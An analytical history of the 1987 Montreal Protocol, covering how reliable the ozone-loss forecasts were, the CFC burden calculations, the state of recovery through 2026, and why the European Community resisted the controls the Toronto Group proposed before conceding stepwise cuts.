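Defenders of the 1987 treaty argue that governments could agree in 1990 to end CFC production because the treaty's limits had already made firms look for substitutes. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* explains that participants call this approach “start and strengthen”. They are responding to the objection that the treaty might have been unnecessary, since governments agreed to the phase-out only after the evidence had improved and could have waited six months for the Ozone Trends Panel and begun with stronger evidence.

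Parson's history gives the reply some support. In 1979, with no international limit in prospect, the more optimistic of the two American studies put the largest possible cut at 50%. In 1989, two years after governments had made that cut compulsory, the technology panel thought a cut of more than 95% was possible by 2000. The chemistry of refrigeration was the same in both years, but by 1989 firms had a reason to look for alternatives and tell each other what they found. Reinstein likewise says the treaty succeeded as a signal to industry to get substitutes working.

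But firms were not responding to the treaty alone. DuPont had resumed its own search in 1986, when it expected regulation but there was no treaty yet. The Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the signing, so the 50% cut was the main threat to industry only for those six months. After that, companies also had to prepare for a complete ban, and Parson acknowledges that calls for tighter limits made them more eager to cooperate.

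In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Robert Falkner, who studies business and environmental politics, sees some truth in the idea that regulation drove the technology but gives more weight to the power of the companies that controlled it. If only a few firms can make a substitute, governments depend on them to learn what is feasible and may set limits based on what those firms are prepared to do.

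The treaty saved time even if it was not the main reason firms looked for substitutes. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna conference to the Protocol. If they had started in March 1988 and worked at the same pace, they would have agreed their first limits in September 1990, three months after they actually agreed in London to end CFC production. The stronger evidence available by then might have sped up the talks, but delegates would still have had to settle how to measure consumption, what to do about trade and how to treat developing countries.

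## How reliable the predictions were in 1987

Governments that wanted stronger evidence before acting could point out that the forecasts kept changing. Rowland and Molina at first expected CFCs to destroy 7–13% of stratospheric ozone over a hundred years, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a critical article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Between 1976 and 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates, and the highest was at least four times the lowest.

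### The changing estimates

| Assessment | Eventual loss of column ozone | What moved the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, 1976 | 7.5% | Chemists had realised that chlorine nitrate can store chlorine harmlessly |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster than expected |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% | New rates for reactions that remove hydroxyl |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% | Further revisions of reaction rates |
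| WMO and NASA, 1985 | 5–9% | Small changes in several reaction rates |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two figures, and NJIT's chronology gives the next two. The figures are predictions of the ozone loss that would build up over many decades if countries kept emitting CFCs at about the same rate. In 1979 the Academy's panel expected half of the 16.5% loss to occur within 30 years. The prediction of about 10% that negotiators heard in 1987 is not comparable, because it was based on emissions growing by 3% a year. Douglass and colleagues describe the 1982 range as a forecast for growing use, but WMO had given the same range in 1981 for constant emissions.

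Hydroxyl matters because it frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. In the late 1970s, laboratory measurements showed that hydroperoxyl (HO₂) reacts with nitric oxide to form hydroxyl much faster than chemists had assumed. With more hydroxyl in the models, more chlorine stayed active and the predicted ozone loss roughly doubled. Later measurements of the reactions that use up hydroxyl lowered the predicted loss again.

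None of this cast doubt on whether chlorine destroys ozone. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues), a chapter of the WMO–NASA assessment, attributes most of the variation to reaction rates that chemists had measured poorly and reactions they had overlooked.

Small corrections could change the predicted total loss so much because it is the difference between two larger effects. Chlorine destroys ozone mainly at an altitude of about 40 km. This lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where it makes new ozone that replaces part of the loss.

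The models agreed closely about ozone loss at 40 km. Four groups calculated how much of the ozone at that height would eventually disappear if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, and their results ranged from 62% to 64%. For the whole column, the results ranged from 4.9% to 7%, a much wider spread in proportion. When the modellers allowed for changes in temperature, the range at 40 km widened to 56–81%, but every group still found that chlorine would destroy more than half the ozone there. Scientists therefore had good reason to trust the mechanism but doubt any single figure for the total loss.

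Measurements could not show at the time whether the predictions were right. A 1981 paper on UNEP's website, apparently from chemical manufacturers, reports three statistical studies of ozone in the 1970s, by the University of Wisconsin, Princeton University and DuPont. They found increases of 0.8%, 1.7% and 1%, each smaller than its margin of error. The paper also cites calculations that CFCs, carbon dioxide and aircraft together would cause no significant change in ozone until after 2000. The lack of a visible loss was therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory was hard to test because it predicted no measurable change for about twenty years.

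### Six models and one set of assumptions

Research groups had usually chosen their own scenarios, so officials who saw two different forecasts could not easily tell whether the modellers disagreed about chemistry or had assumed different emissions. For the 1985 assessment, Johnston and Kaufman's panel tried to remove this confusion by writing a standard set of scenarios and inviting modellers to run them with the same reaction rates and the same figures for sunlight. Each group kept its own treatment of how air moves.

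Six groups ran one-dimensional models, which represent the atmosphere as a single column of air and ignore differences between latitudes. The groups came from two American research organisations, Harvard University, a Belgian institute, the Max Planck Institute in West Germany, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. DuPont continued to argue that the danger was distant, but it could hardly dismiss the calculations as the work of outsiders when its own group had taken part.

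The table gives results from the groups that allowed for changes in temperature. Not every group ran every scenario.

| Scenario | Change in column ozone |
|---|---|
| CFC emissions stay at the 1980 level | 6–9% loss |
| Chlorine reaches 8 parts per billion | 4–9% loss |
| The same, with twice the methane and 20% more nitrous oxide | 2–6% loss |
| The same, with twice the carbon dioxide as well | from a 0.2% gain to a 5% loss |
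| Chlorine reaches 15 parts per billion | 9–22% loss |
| The same, with the increases in all three other gases | 4–14% loss |

The same amount of chlorine could cause a serious loss of ozone or almost none, depending on the levels of other gases such as methane and carbon dioxide. In some models these gases cancelled the effect of chlorine at 8 parts per billion, but they could not cancel it at 15 parts per billion in any model. A government could reasonably hope that methane and carbon dioxide would hide the damage for a while, but it could not safely let CFCs increase without limit on that assumption.

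In the scenario where some models showed no net loss of total ozone, at least a third of the ozone at 40 km still disappeared. Some of the assessment's models that accounted for latitude also predicted losses in temperate and polar regions well above the global average.

Albritton says policymakers valued the assessment because about 200 scientists from several countries had contributed and because it covered climate as well as ozone. It gave governments a common text, so a delegation that preferred an older estimate, whether 16.5% or the Academy's 2–4%, now had to explain why. The modellers who met at Würzburg in April 1987 also used shared scenarios.

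Even with the common text, the predictions of the most optimistic and most pessimistic models still differed by more than a factor of two in several scenarios. Future emissions were just as uncertain, since the projected amount of CFCs in the air over the next 80 years varied by a factor of three across plausible growth rates.

### Counting chlorine instead of ozone

Officials could avoid much of the disagreement between models by asking how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere rather than how much ozone it would destroy. To answer that, they needed only the compounds' emissions, their lifetimes and the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule. Johnston and colleagues presented some of their results this way because the compound that chlorine comes from makes little difference to its effect on ozone.

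In the scenario with 8 parts per billion of chlorine, the air contains 0.8 parts per billion of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms per molecule, and 2.2 of CFC-12, which has two. These gases contribute 2.4 and 4.4 parts per billion of chlorine, and the background of about 1.3 brings the total to 8.1. The main chlorine gases together contributed about 2.5 parts per billion of chlorine in 1980, according to the concentrations the panel listed, so chlorine would have had to triple to reach this scenario.

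The Protocol limits tonnes of chemicals, weighted by their power to destroy ozone, and sets no target for ozone itself. A delegate who expected a 3% loss of ozone could therefore support the same limit as one who expected 9%.

Counting chlorine could show that the pressure on the ozone layer was rising, but not how much pressure was dangerous. Scientists still use a version of the method for Antarctica. They add up chlorine and bromine, counting each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms, and allow for the time the gases take to get there.

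### Why halving emissions would not stop the build-up

CFCs disappear slowly because only about 1% of the atmosphere's mass rises high enough each year for ultraviolet light to break down much of the CFC in it, according to Douglass and colleagues. As a result, CFC-11 lasts an average of 52 years and CFC-12 an average of 102. In 1987 Albritton used a round 100 years for most such compounds.

The quantity of a gas in the air, its burden, changes according to

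dB/dt = E − B/T

where B is the burden, E is annual emissions and T is the lifetime. If emissions stay constant, the burden rises until the amount destroyed each year equals the amount emitted. At that point B = E × T. A bath with a partly open drain behaves in the same way, since the water rises until its weight pushes it out as fast as the tap lets it in.

For 1980, the assessment put emissions of CFC-12 at 433,000 tonnes a year and its concentration at 285 parts per trillion, or about 6.1 million tonnes in the atmosphere. Given CFC-12's lifetime of 102 years, sunlight was destroying only about 60,000 tonnes a year, about a seventh of what countries were emitting. The next table applies the equation to different cuts in emissions, starting from the amount in the atmosphere in 1980.

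| Annual emissions of CFC-12 | Burden after 50 years (million tonnes) | Eventual burden (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the 1980 level | 20.9 | 44.2 |
| 50% cut | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| 86% cut | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Complete stop | 3.7 | 0 |

Halving emissions would still have let the atmospheric burden double in 50 years and eventually reach more than three and a half times its 1980 level. To stop it from rising, countries would have had to cut emissions by about 86%. For CFC-11, the required cut is about 74% using the modern estimate of its atmospheric lifetime, or 87% using Albritton's round figure of 100 years.

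These are approximate figures for 1980, and the burden was larger by 1987. They also assume an immediate change in emissions, but CFCs keep leaking from old refrigerators and foams after production falls. Even so, the Protocol's 50% cut would not have stopped the build-up, whereas the cuts of perhaps 95% that American officials proposed in December 1986 would have.

Even a 95% cut would have brought CFC-12 down only slowly, from 6.1 million tonnes to about 4.6 million after 50 years. Anyone who accepted the CFCs' lifetimes could therefore see that the 1987 limits would slow the buildup of chlorine but not stop it, whatever the models predicted for ozone. This was also the most secure part of the science. By 1971, James Lovelock and colleagues had found that almost all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever produced was still in the air.

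### What the models left out

Johnston and colleagues hoped that by 1985 scientists were less likely to have missed critical reactions. The discovery of the ozone hole that year showed that they had missed a whole class of reactions.

The models included only reactions between gases, so they left out the reactions on polar cloud particles that release chlorine from hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Explorers had reported these clouds at the beginning of the twentieth century, but chemists did not see their importance until they tried to explain the ozone hole.

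The clouds also keep the chlorine active for longer. Their particles contain nitric acid, and the largest ones fall out of the stratosphere, removing the acid. With less reactive nitrogen left in the air, less chlorine can turn back into chlorine nitrate.

Antarctica has the right conditions for months. At 20 km the temperature drops below −80°C in mid-May and usually stays below that until mid-October, so clouds are still present when the spring sun returns. Most CFCs come from the Northern Hemisphere, but winds spread them through the lower atmosphere within a couple of years. Air then takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics through the stratosphere to Antarctica.

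The omission made the forecasts far too low for Antarctica, and nobody foresaw that the losses there would come only in spring. The 5–9% range in the 1985 assessment measured disagreement among models that all lacked the same chemistry, so a delegate who read it as a limit on how much ozone could be lost would have been badly misled.

In 1974 chemists correctly warned that CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone, but they did not predict the most dramatic result, the Antarctic ozone hole. To forecast ozone loss accurately, they also needed to know every important reaction, how the air moves, how the amounts of several other gases would change and how much the CFC industry would grow. The mechanism was reason enough for concern, and without the other information no one had good grounds to be confident that losses would stay small.

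### What would have happened without controls

Nobody can check the forecasts for uncontrolled emissions directly, because governments controlled the emissions. Scientists instead use world-avoided studies, which simulate the ozone layer without the Protocol. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions of CFCs and halons grow by 3% every year. They compare it with one of the future expected under the treaty.

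| | Without the Protocol | Under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone in October 2014 | Regularly below 100 Dobson units | About 150 units |
| Antarctic ozone in October 2060 | Below 50 units | Above 300 units |
| Chlorine and bromine over Antarctica, 2060 | About 17 times the 1980 level | About 2 parts per billion, still above the natural level |
| Rest of the world, 2060 | Large losses everywhere | No such losses |

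The simulation uses the same growth rate as the scenario behind the 10% loss that Albritton reported to the negotiators. Modern models include cloud chemistry that the older ones lacked, so the simulation suggests that uncontrolled growth would have been considerably more dangerous than the negotiators had heard.

The study's weak point is its assumption that emissions would keep growing by 3% a year. That is slower than the 9% of the early 1970s, but from 1987 to 2060 it would multiply emissions by more than eight. Governments and firms would have had to keep expanding production while ozone visibly collapsed. They probably would not have, since the United States had already banned most CFC sprays and EPA was under a court deadline to consider further controls. So although the study is good evidence of what that much chlorine would do, it is poor evidence that the world would have emitted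 it.

A fairer comparison would be with a world that acted late. Even a delay would have been harmful, because nobody can remove CFCs from the air once they have escaped. According to the equation for the burden, about 60% of the CFC-12 would still be there 50 years after all emissions stopped.

### The present state of recovery

The theory also predicts that ozone will return as chlorine falls, which scientists can test. Chlorine in the upper stratosphere peaked at about 3.5 parts per billion around 1998. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole. The slow decline is consistent with the long lifetimes of these substances.

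The size of the hole varies too much from year to year for any single year to be a good measure of recovery. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October (NOAA, 2026).

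Chlorine changes too little from one year to the next to explain a reversal like that, but the weather can explain it. In 2026, the disturbances from the lower atmosphere that normally slow the winds around Antarctica were unusually weak, so the area of very cold air was larger. Weather can also make a hole smaller. Douglass and colleagues attributed the small hole of 2012 to a warm winter rather than to the treaty.

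Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, relies on other evidence. He takes the hole's forming later in the season in recent years as a sign of healing. He also estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at the peak they reached in 2000. That estimate depends on a calculation, but it is more informative than comparing two years with different weather.

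Ozone over the northern mid-latitudes (35°–60° N) has not fully recovered either. It is about 2% below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Portuguese-language account of WMO's figures.

In the 2022 WMO and UNEP assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, provided governments kept their policies in place. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that WMO and UNEP have published the executive summary of the next edition and that the full report is due at the end of 2026.

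Newer work suggests that recovery may come later than those dates. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products. Governments allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. But *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that industrial emissions are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade, which would move full recovery towards the 2070s, and also lists space debris as a cause. A delay would mean that the treaty covered too little and that governments underestimated emissions from factories. It would be consistent with the chemistry, which predicts slower recovery if more chlorine escapes.

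### Was the threat overstated?

Reason magazine argued in 1992 that predictions of ozone loss had “fluctuated wildly”, and that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. The first point is correct, and Johnston and colleagues were themselves surprised that estimates for such a simple problem had ranged from 15–20% down to 3–5%. The second is correct for some combinations of gases, as their scenarios show, but the increase came from other pollutants that masked the effect of chlorine, and the calculation left out the polar clouds.

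The forecasts' instability alone does not show that scientists exaggerated, since unstable forecasts can be too low as well as too high. To judge that, the forecasts have to be compared with what happened to ozone. Over Antarctica, the loss was far greater than anyone had predicted. Over the United States, annual ozone had fallen by 3.5–5.5% since 1979, according to an early-1990s document by NRDC, an environmental group that campaigned for controls. That was at least as much as the eventual global loss the Academy had expected in 1984. The comparison is only rough, because losses over the United States should exceed the global average. Still, anyone who relied on the 1984 estimate would have underestimated the danger.

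Sceptics have a better case against some later warnings. In January 1992 NASA reported that broad areas from the Arctic to the Caribbean could rapidly lose ozone through the same chemistry as in Antarctica, and NRDC repeated the warning. No comparable northern hole appeared, although chlorine kept rising for several more years. By 2014 nobody had observed ozone below 180 Dobson units in the Arctic, though such levels are routine over Antarctica. The Arctic stratosphere is usually too warm for such severe losses, because mountains and the contrast between land and sea disturb the winds that would otherwise isolate it. In exceptionally cold winters, such as 1997 and 2011, Arctic losses were significant but much smaller than those in the south.

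The forecasts of harm to health are harder to test than those of ozone loss, because ultraviolet light at the ground depends on cloud and pollution as well as ozone. Annual doses in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995, mostly because there has been less cloud. Neither increases like this nor the small or falling readings that sceptics cited in the 1980s show whether the predictions made then were right. The estimates of millions of extra cancers also assumed ozone losses that governments prevented by restricting the chemicals responsible.

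## Why the European Community resisted controls that the Toronto Group wanted

In January 1985 an American official told a UNEP working group in Geneva that governments should reduce CFC emissions soon, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985). He cited recent model results suggesting that once chlorine reached a critical level, ozone loss could be steep and impossible to reverse quickly. A month later the European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) cited what was probably the same research but concluded that a ceiling on growth would be enough, because chlorine would reach that level only if CFC production grew several-fold.

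If the European Community and the Toronto Group were reading the same forecasts, the forecasts alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Their disagreement is therefore a useful test of how much governments' interests mattered.

### Each side proposed what it had already done

The Toronto Group brought together the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Finland. It proposed four sets of controls, from which each country could choose one. The EC responded by proposing a single set for all countries.

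| Proposal | Limit on CFCs in sprays | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto Group, option 1 | 80% cut from the peak year | None |
| Toronto Group, option 2 | Ban, except for essential uses | None |
| Toronto Group, option 3 | 70% cut from the peak year | Freeze on production capacity |
| Toronto Group, option 4 | None | 20% cut in all CFC use |
| European Community | 30% cut, from the 1976 level in its own case | Freeze on production capacity |

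The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already banned most CFC sprays, so they could choose option 2 at almost no cost. The EC's proposal suited the EC just as well. In 1980 its ministers had frozen production capacity and ordered a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in sprays by the end of 1981. CFC sales for sprays had already fallen by 28%, so the cut was nearly complete when they ordered it.

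The EC proposed freezing production capacity, but European plants were running at about 65% of capacity. They could therefore have raised output by about 55%, from roughly 310,000 tonnes to 480,000, without exceeding the limit.

Both sides saw the weakness in the other's plan. The American official said that irreparable damage might occur before the EC's ceiling had any effect, and that once it did have an effect, countries would have to give up uses that were harder to replace than sprays. The Commission called the Toronto Group's menu a “multi-option to disaster” and answered that cutting sprays would leave every other use free to grow. From 1976 to 1983, sales for sprays had fallen by half, but sales for other uses had grown by 4.5% a year.

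The Commission's figures for 1983 allow a rough comparison between a ban on CFC sprays and a ceiling on output. The companies it counted sold 212,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs for sprays and 433,000 tonnes for everything else. Suppose demand then grew by 3% a year. A complete ban on CFC sprays would have cut output by a third at once, but growth in other uses would have returned it to its 1983 level in about 13 years. Under a worldwide ceiling as loose as the EC's, output would have risen by 55% over about 15 years and then stopped rising. Total emissions since 1983 would have been lower with the ban until about 2030, and lower with the ceiling after that.

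A government that cared only about ozone would have wanted both limits. UNEP's governing council had recommended both in 1980, asking countries that used a lot of CFCs to cut back significantly and governments not to add capacity. The Toronto Group's third option combined them, but countries could choose a different option. Each side instead pressed for the limit it had already adopted, and neither gave way before the Vienna conference in March 1985. UNEP recorded that when talks resumed in December 1986, the American delegate regretted that governments had not agreed on controls at Vienna.

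### The European case for a ceiling

The EC's position was more reasonable in early 1985 than it looks now. The US National Academy of Sciences had just lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, and nobody had yet published the Antarctic measurements. In October 1984 UNEP's own scientific committee had concluded that total ozone would probably stay much the same for decades if CFC output did not multiply. The Commission also had a practical argument for limiting production, since inspectors could monitor a few producers far more easily than thousands of users.

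But the Commission relied on forecasts of total ozone. The American official pointed out that even models predicting a small total loss showed large changes at particular altitudes, and the EC's plan did not account for these changes.

European officials also doubted that industry could replace CFCs outside sprays. Some American research supported them, according to *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. Studies for the EPA between 1978 and 1982 found potential substitutes for only a third of CFC uses. But the lack of substitutes was partly a result of the lack of regulation. ICI, the British company that was Europe's largest CFC producer, spent £5 million on alternatives in the 1970s and stopped when regulation began to look unlikely. Its chief executive later said that further work would have taken place in a "commercial vacuum".

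Suspicion of American motives went back to Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. Americans had worried in the early 1970s that such aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and the United States later gave Concorde only limited landing rights. Some British and French officials thought the campaign against CFCs was another attempt to sabotage Concorde. Others thought American firms wanted to sell Europe substitutes for CFC sprays.

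DuPont had stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980, so any Europeans who believed it had been secretly perfecting them for years were wrong. But the Europeans were right that a worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have cost European firms more than American ones and helped American firms that already made alternatives.

### What European producers stood to lose

Critics of the EC thought its scientific doubts were mostly a cover for business interests. In 1976, 73% of the two main CFCs sold in the EC went into sprays, compared with 48% in the United States, so a spray ban would have affected a much larger share of the European industry. European producers also exported more of their output. In 1975, when British CFC exports were worth £70 million, the environment minister Denis Howell warned that a ban could cause “a considerable loss to our balance of payments”.

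Spare capacity also made cuts more expensive. Chemical plants have high fixed costs, so when output falls, a plant already running at two-thirds of capacity is likely to become unprofitable sooner than one running at full capacity.

Benedick told the US Senate in 2005 that the EC's position rested largely on self-serving data and claims from ICI, the French firm Atochem and the West German firm Hoechst. He said that company executives often served on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across an EC negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

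The presence of companies at the talks proves little about their influence. The European spray and chemical industry federations openly attended UNEP's October 1984 session, and American chemical industry representatives accompanied Reinstein at some later talks. The letterhead is better evidence, because it suggests that a company helped to write the EC's instructions. But a French official told Rowlands in 1991 that his government had consulted Atochem without letting it dictate policy.

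Benedick is less convincing when he says that Britain stopped funding its Antarctic ozone research in 1985 for “obvious political motives”, because he cites no document that shows the motive. In the same testimony, he repeats the story that satellite software automatically rejected the low ozone readings, a story NASA's own scientists have corrected.

### The Community's members disagreed

West Germany argued for strong European rules in the late 1970s, and its measures accounted for most of the early fall in CFC sprays. Yet it was one of the EC's three main CFC producers and the home of Hoechst. If the interests of chemical companies had decided each country's position, West Germany should have sided with Britain and France.

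Denmark decided in 1984 to ban CFC sprays from 1987. The Netherlands had no comparable ban, but it supported the negotiations. By January 1985 eight governments had helped fund or host the working group's sessions, and the Netherlands was the only EC member among them. A Dutch official also chaired the group.

Britain and France led the resistance, generally with Italian support. Because EC ministers had to decide unanimously, the governments that wanted the weakest controls could hold back all the others. The EC's official position therefore understated European support for controls, and it could change quickly if Britain and France changed their minds.

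### From spray cans to a limit on all uses

UNEP held a workshop in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986 to get past the deadlock. The 75 participants repeated the old arguments. The Toronto Group wanted worldwide limits on sprays, but the Europeans would discuss only a ceiling on production. Rowlands quotes an account that called the meeting a “grave disappointment”, full of bad temper.

The second part of the workshop went better. It was held in Leesburg, Virginia, on 8–12 September (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986). The discussion moved from banning particular uses to limiting total emissions, which was closer to what the EC wanted. The Toronto Group had lost the plan that suited it best, but it could now ask for much deeper cuts.

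The EC then made concessions in stages. The table sets the EC's approximate 1985 output at 100 and uses the same figure for 1986.

| Date | EC position | Output or use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Freeze on production capacity | 155 |
| December 1986 | Limit on production, possibly at the 1986 level | 100 |
| April 1987 | Freeze, then a 20% cut | 80 |
| September 1987 | Freeze, then cuts of 20% and 50% | 50 |

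The first step was the largest in the table but the easiest for the EC, which gave up only the right to expand. The later steps required European firms to make or sell less than they already did.

The EC also accepted limits on more chemicals. Its 1985 plan covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. By the time of the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, a paper for Reagan's cabinet, the EC had accepted limits on CFC-113 as well, and American officials expected it to agree to the others.

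### Production or consumption?

Once delegates had agreed to limit total amounts, they had to decide what to count. The EC wanted to limit production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, which counts imports but not exports.

Reinstein says in his ADST oral history that Europe exported about 40% of its output. The next table shows how a 50% cut would affect a producer that makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 40.

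| Rule | Production | Home use | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% cut in production only | 50 | Up to 50 | Whatever is left |
| 50% cut in consumption only | No limit | 30 | No limit |
| 50% cut in both | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The same, with the Protocol's full production allowance | 65 | 30 | 35 |

With a limit on production alone, Europe could have kept its own users almost fully supplied by cutting exports, leaving its foreign customers short. Reinstein thought this would have given Europe a “lock on the global market”. With a limit on consumption alone, manufacturers could have kept producing unlimited amounts for export.

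Reinstein recalls working out a solution over dinner with a friend from the European Commission, apparently during the Geneva talks of April 1987. They decided that the protocol had to limit both production and consumption and give producers some flexibility. Running a plant below about 70% of capacity made no economic sense, so companies needed to be able to close some plants and run the rest nearly full, even if the plants were in different countries.

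Neither man could propose this himself because each had instructions to hold to his own side's position, so they asked Ingrid Kokeras of Sweden to do it. She was speaking for the European Free Trade Association, a group of countries outside the EC. When she presented the idea, both men called it interesting and promised to take it home.

According to Reinstein, the EC agreed to the compromise fairly easily, but EPA refused. He was still arguing with EPA when the Montreal session opened in September, and he got the compromise through that week over EPA's objections.

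This is one man's recollection, and it reflects well on him. He may also have had his own reasons for finding EPA unreasonable, since the National Security Archive names his office, the US Trade Representative, among those that Shultz had to stop from weakening the treaty. But his account fits the EC's earlier preference for production limits and the treaty's final text.

Rowlands, with a different emphasis, says the Europeans insisted on stricter limits on consumption than on production to protect their exports. The two accounts are compatible if the EC first accepted a limit on consumption and then bargained for looser limits on production. In the last row of the table, the producer keeps 35 of its 40 tonnes of exports. The EC got much of what it wanted, although the allowance was only for certain purposes.

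### One party or twelve?

The EC also wanted the treaty to treat it as a single unit. In January 1982 its ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EC itself to join an ozone convention, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1984). The EC had its own legal authority in the matter because it had already made common rules on CFCs, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1984)549* (1984). Three years after the authorisation, the EC's representative objected to a draft that would let the EC join only if at least one of its members did.

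The consumption limit made it matter in practice whether the EC legally counted as one unit. If each member had to meet its own limit, a country that bought more CFCs from a neighbour could break the treaty even while total European use fell. If the EC counted as one unit, trade between its members would cancel out in the total.

At Montreal, the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, worried that recognising the Community as an economic entity would set a precedent. New Zealand proposed the final compromise between the Americans and the Europeans, and delegates referred it to Washington and Brussels for approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Impasse Broken; Formal Approval Due Today*. Under the Protocol, EC members can meet their consumption limits jointly, provided the Community and all its members join, but each member still has its own production limit.

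### What made the Community move?

Historians and participants have offered several explanations for the EC's concessions, and the dates rule out some of them for particular steps.

| Step | Events that came before it |
|---|---|
| Production limit instead of a freeze on capacity, by December 1986 | News of the ozone hole; the WMO–NASA assessment; the change of approach at Leesburg |
| 20% cut, by April 1987 | Belgium takes over the EC presidency from Britain; American threat of trade measures; modellers meet at Würzburg |
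| 50% cut, by September 1987 | ICI drops its total opposition to further cuts; Denmark takes over the presidency |

The American threat came in February 1987. Rowlands says that European officials feared the United States would act alone and then restrict imports from countries that had not followed its example. According to UNEP's record, the chairman, Winfried Lang, noticed at the end of that month's session that delegations had become more willing to consider cuts. The timing is consistent with the threat having influenced the Community, but Lang was describing the meeting as a whole.

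American diplomats had been pressing other governments since before the formal talks. Notes to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* show that Washington asked its embassies on 7 November 1986 to discuss the coming session with their host governments, and sent the embassies draft treaty articles two weeks later. These approaches could have contributed to the EC's first step as well as its later ones.

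The Würzburg meeting may have contributed to the EC's offer of a 20% cut, which came only weeks later, but it cannot explain the December position. The ozone hole was known early enough to have influenced every step. Watson recalled that it impressed European delegates, but that does not show that it changed their instructions.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, emphasizes German politics and writes that the EC gave up its resistance after the German Greens first entered parliament. The Greens won those seats in 1983, two years before the Commission attacked the Toronto Group's plan, so the election did not change the EC's position quickly. But the Greens could have kept pressure on the West German government, which argued for precaution in April 1987.

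The presidency rotates among members every six months, and the country holding it chairs ministers' meetings and helps prepare common positions. Denmark was much more favorable to controls than Britain, so the change probably helped at Montreal. But neither Belgium nor Denmark could overrule a British veto.

Britain therefore had to consent, and accounts differ on why it did. Grundmann says that it remained a hardliner until after Montreal and that other members outmanoeuvred it. The political scientist Markus Jachtenfuchs, whom Rowlands quotes, says that Britain softened in the summer of 1987, only after ICI had dropped its total opposition to further reductions. Jachtenfuchs's account better explains how the EC reached a unanimous position, but Grundmann could still be right that Britain disliked the result and gave way to avoid isolation.

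The cut applied to all uses of CFCs, which helps explain ICI's change of position. The EC had resisted a spray ban because it would have borne most of the cost, but a uniform percentage cut was easier for Europe than for the United States. In 1988 sprays still accounted for 45% of CFC use in the EC, compared with 4% in the United States. The EC could therefore achieve about nine-tenths of a 50% cut by removing CFCs from sprays, where substitutes already existed, while American users had to make almost all their reductions in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

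This probably did more than any other change to make a 50% cut bearable in Europe. It does not explain why the EC agreed to any cut, since making none would have been cheaper still. American pressure and the members that already favoured controls seem the most likely causes, with the agreement among modellers making it harder to refuse.

Benedick, Reinstein and Grundmann all think that European governments were protecting their industries, but they differ about the Americans. Benedick describes an American delegation that relied on the science to make its case. Reinstein, who served on the same delegation, calls the talks a "quasi-trade negotiation" between officials representing companies that were ahead in developing substitutes and companies that were behind. This admission is especially useful because it counts against his own side. He also blames a personal quarrel between Benedick and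 Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the head of the Commission's environment department. Grundmann adds that American producers wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

The Commission's papers from 1984 and 1985 record the EC's case before it began to make concessions, so they cannot show why it did. The best evidence would be the British government's instructions to its negotiators between April and September 1987. Jachtenfuchs is probably right if those instructions became more flexible only after ICI changed its position. If they became more flexible before then, Britain was responding to something other than its largest producer.

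## The 1987 proposal of hats and sunscreen instead of CFC cuts

While the EC was moving towards deeper cuts in the spring of 1987, several departments in Washington were trying to move the American position away from them. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, made the best-remembered suggestion, that Americans could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The wider dispute is the best test of whether cost-benefit analysis decided American policy, because White House economists presented their analysis during it.

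### Where the American position came from

NRDC filed the lawsuit that put EPA under a court deadline. Morris credits the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with the petition that forced the agency to draw up a plan for the ozone layer. In November 1986 the State Department expected EPA to propose a decision on further CFC controls by 1 May 1987. By that May the deadline had moved to 1 December, after the Montreal conference, which gave negotiators time to finish a treaty first.

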